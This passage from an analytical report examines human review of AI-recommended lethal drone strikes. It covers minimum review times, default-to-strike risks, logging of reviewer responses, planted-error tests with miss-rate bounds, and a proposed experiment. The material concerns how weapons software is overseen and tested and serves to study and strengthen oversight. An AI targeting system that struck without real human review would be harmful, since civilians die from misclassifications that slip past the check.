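The limits on place and time determine how much harm classification errors can do. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour cross the area and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, two hours of advance consent would lead to 0.2 wrong strikes on average, and a full day would lead to 2.4. On a closed road with no civilian traffic, the figure would be close to zero. A cap on the number of strikes would also limit the damage if the software made far more errors than expected.

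### Minimum review times

ARI proposes that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal strike and the strike itself. Its main evidence is that drivers taking back control of automated cars needed at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of the situation, and extra time helped until about seven. ARI also cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to tell friend from enemy. But those delays made the information old, so the finding is weak evidence for how long a reviewer should spend judging fresh information.

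Five seconds is probably too short to judge a nomination, though it may be long enough to notice one. If judgements average 20 seconds in the exponential model, a reviewer would finish only 22% of them in that time. In a veto design, the other 78% of nominations would go ahead before the reviewer had finished judging them. ARI describes five seconds as a minimum, though, and expects commanders to allow longer where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

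In a veto design, a minimum time guarantees the reviewer some opportunity to object, but in a consent design it only prevents a very fast "yes", and a reviewer can spend the five seconds looking elsewhere. Showing the video first and the software's label afterwards, as in the 30-second wait that *To Trust or to Think* tested, would give the reviewer something useful to do with the time.

Other proposals do not set a specific time limit. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) calls for realistic time standards and argues that a person who has very little time to veto a machine has no true control. According to Just Security, the military AI bills that US senators introduced in 2026 do not specify how much time operators need. The Cove describes a fictional night-time strike in which the commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds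 to give advice.

The main objection is that delay can lead to deaths. ARI acknowledges that a five-second rule would put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy without one, so ARI would let commanders waive it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be different.

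Whether the objection holds depends on how soon the launchers will fire. Suppose five extra seconds prevent two wrong strikes in every hundred nominations, and each strike would have killed five people, so the delay saves ten lives. Ninety of the hundred nominations are real launchers, each of which kills four people when it fires. If each fires about once a day, the delay leads to about 0.02 deaths in total. If each will fire within the next minute, seven or eight will fire during those five seconds and kill about 30 people. The delay saves lives overall in the first case but not in the second. A waiver should therefore depend on evidence that a launch is imminent, not on the general pace of the war, which does not make a parked launcher more urgent.

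### Recording what reviewers do

A log should record separately when the screen displayed a nomination, when the reviewer opened it, which evidence they viewed and how they answered. It should record timeouts and link failures as different events, and should never list a strike that went ahead without an answer as "approved". *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, recommends combining time stamps with records of reviewer effort, errors and rework, and studying the whole spread of completion times instead of only the average.

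Just Security found that the bills' reporting rules focus on technical failures, and that few require reports on failures in how people and machines work together. If the software worked as designed and struck a vegetable truck because the reviewer was too busy to answer, the strike might go unreported, since nothing malfunctioned. Reporting rules should therefore cover every wrong strike that went ahead without an answer from the reviewer.

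Even a detailed log can make a review look better than it was. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants did at least some checking of their own in 65 of 71 such tasks, but fixed the defect in only 28. Many reran an example that could not have exposed it. A reviewer might likewise open every image of the truck without looking at the part that shows it is not a launcher.

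### Planting known errors

Testers can measure d by giving reviewers nominations whose correct answers the testers know. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software adds recorded images of weapons or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test.

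For strikes, the tests should be run in exercises or on a copy of the system that is not connected to weapons. If testers planted an invalid nomination in the live system and the safeguard failed, the test could cause a wrong strike. The tests must also include valid nominations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − m)^n. A reviewer with a 10% miss rate would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score is the value of m that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same rule to unreviewed work.

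| Planted errors, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |

One miss in 30 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%. These figures hold only if the errors are independent and equally hard to catch. If 30 reviewers each catch ten errors out of ten, the group has caught all 300, but any one reviewer could still have a miss rate of up to 26%.

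Real errors may be harder to catch than artificial ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI models reviewed computer-chip designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs, but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. People could also spot an artificial error more easily if it looks out of place. Testers should therefore base planted errors on real mistakes, such as a database that still lists a school as a military building.

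The frequency of errors in a test also affects its results. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when only 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. An exercise full of bad nominations would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. But a test with realistically few errors takes much longer. If 2% of nominations are invalid, 300 planted errors require 15,000 nominations, or about 83 hours of work at 20 seconds each.

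Reviewers may also behave differently when they expect a test. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant suspected a trap after learning their first-round results and checked more carefully in the second round. Overall, the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% between rounds, though practice may explain some of the gain. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds for strike reviewers, tests with planted errors close together will overestimate how alert reviewers normally are.

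Testers can space the planted errors irregularly, keep the schedule secret and compare the results with audits of real approvals. They could also test frequently as part of normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates whether test images followed by feedback help people find rare targets. If they do, permanent testing could improve the reviews as well as measure them, but the measured miss rate would then apply only while the testing continued.

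### An experiment that changes only the default

None of the drone experiments shows how the default alone affects wrong strikes when reviewers are busy. Reynolds came closest, but gave participants time to answer almost everything.

A better experiment would randomly assign trained officers to two groups. Both would see the same simulated nominations on the same display, with the same "yes" and "no" buttons and time limit. Both would be told to answer every nomination if they could. The only difference would be one line on the screen, stating that an unanswered nomination "will be struck" or "will not be struck". The nominations would arrive fast enough for officers to leave about a fifth unanswered, and 10% of all nominations would be invalid.

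The researchers could then measure the direct effect of acting on silence by taking one group's answers and calculating which strikes would have followed under the other rule. This would hold reviewers' behaviour fixed, so any remaining difference between the groups would show how the default changed that behaviour, for example by making reviewers slower to answer or less likely to object to an invalid target.

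The experiment would need to be much larger than the earlier ones. Each group would have to judge about 385 invalid nominations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d from 0.6 to 0.5. That number roughly doubles if each reviewer judges 20 invalid nominations and one person's answers are somewhat alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.05). Each group would then need about 38 reviewers, each seeing 250 nominations.

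The scoring should report wrong and missed strikes separately, so that many valid strikes cannot hide the mistakes. Researchers could also tell half of each group that commanders chose the default and the other half that a computer picked it at random. If the default influenced reviewers less when they thought it was random, this would suggest that they read it as a recommendation.
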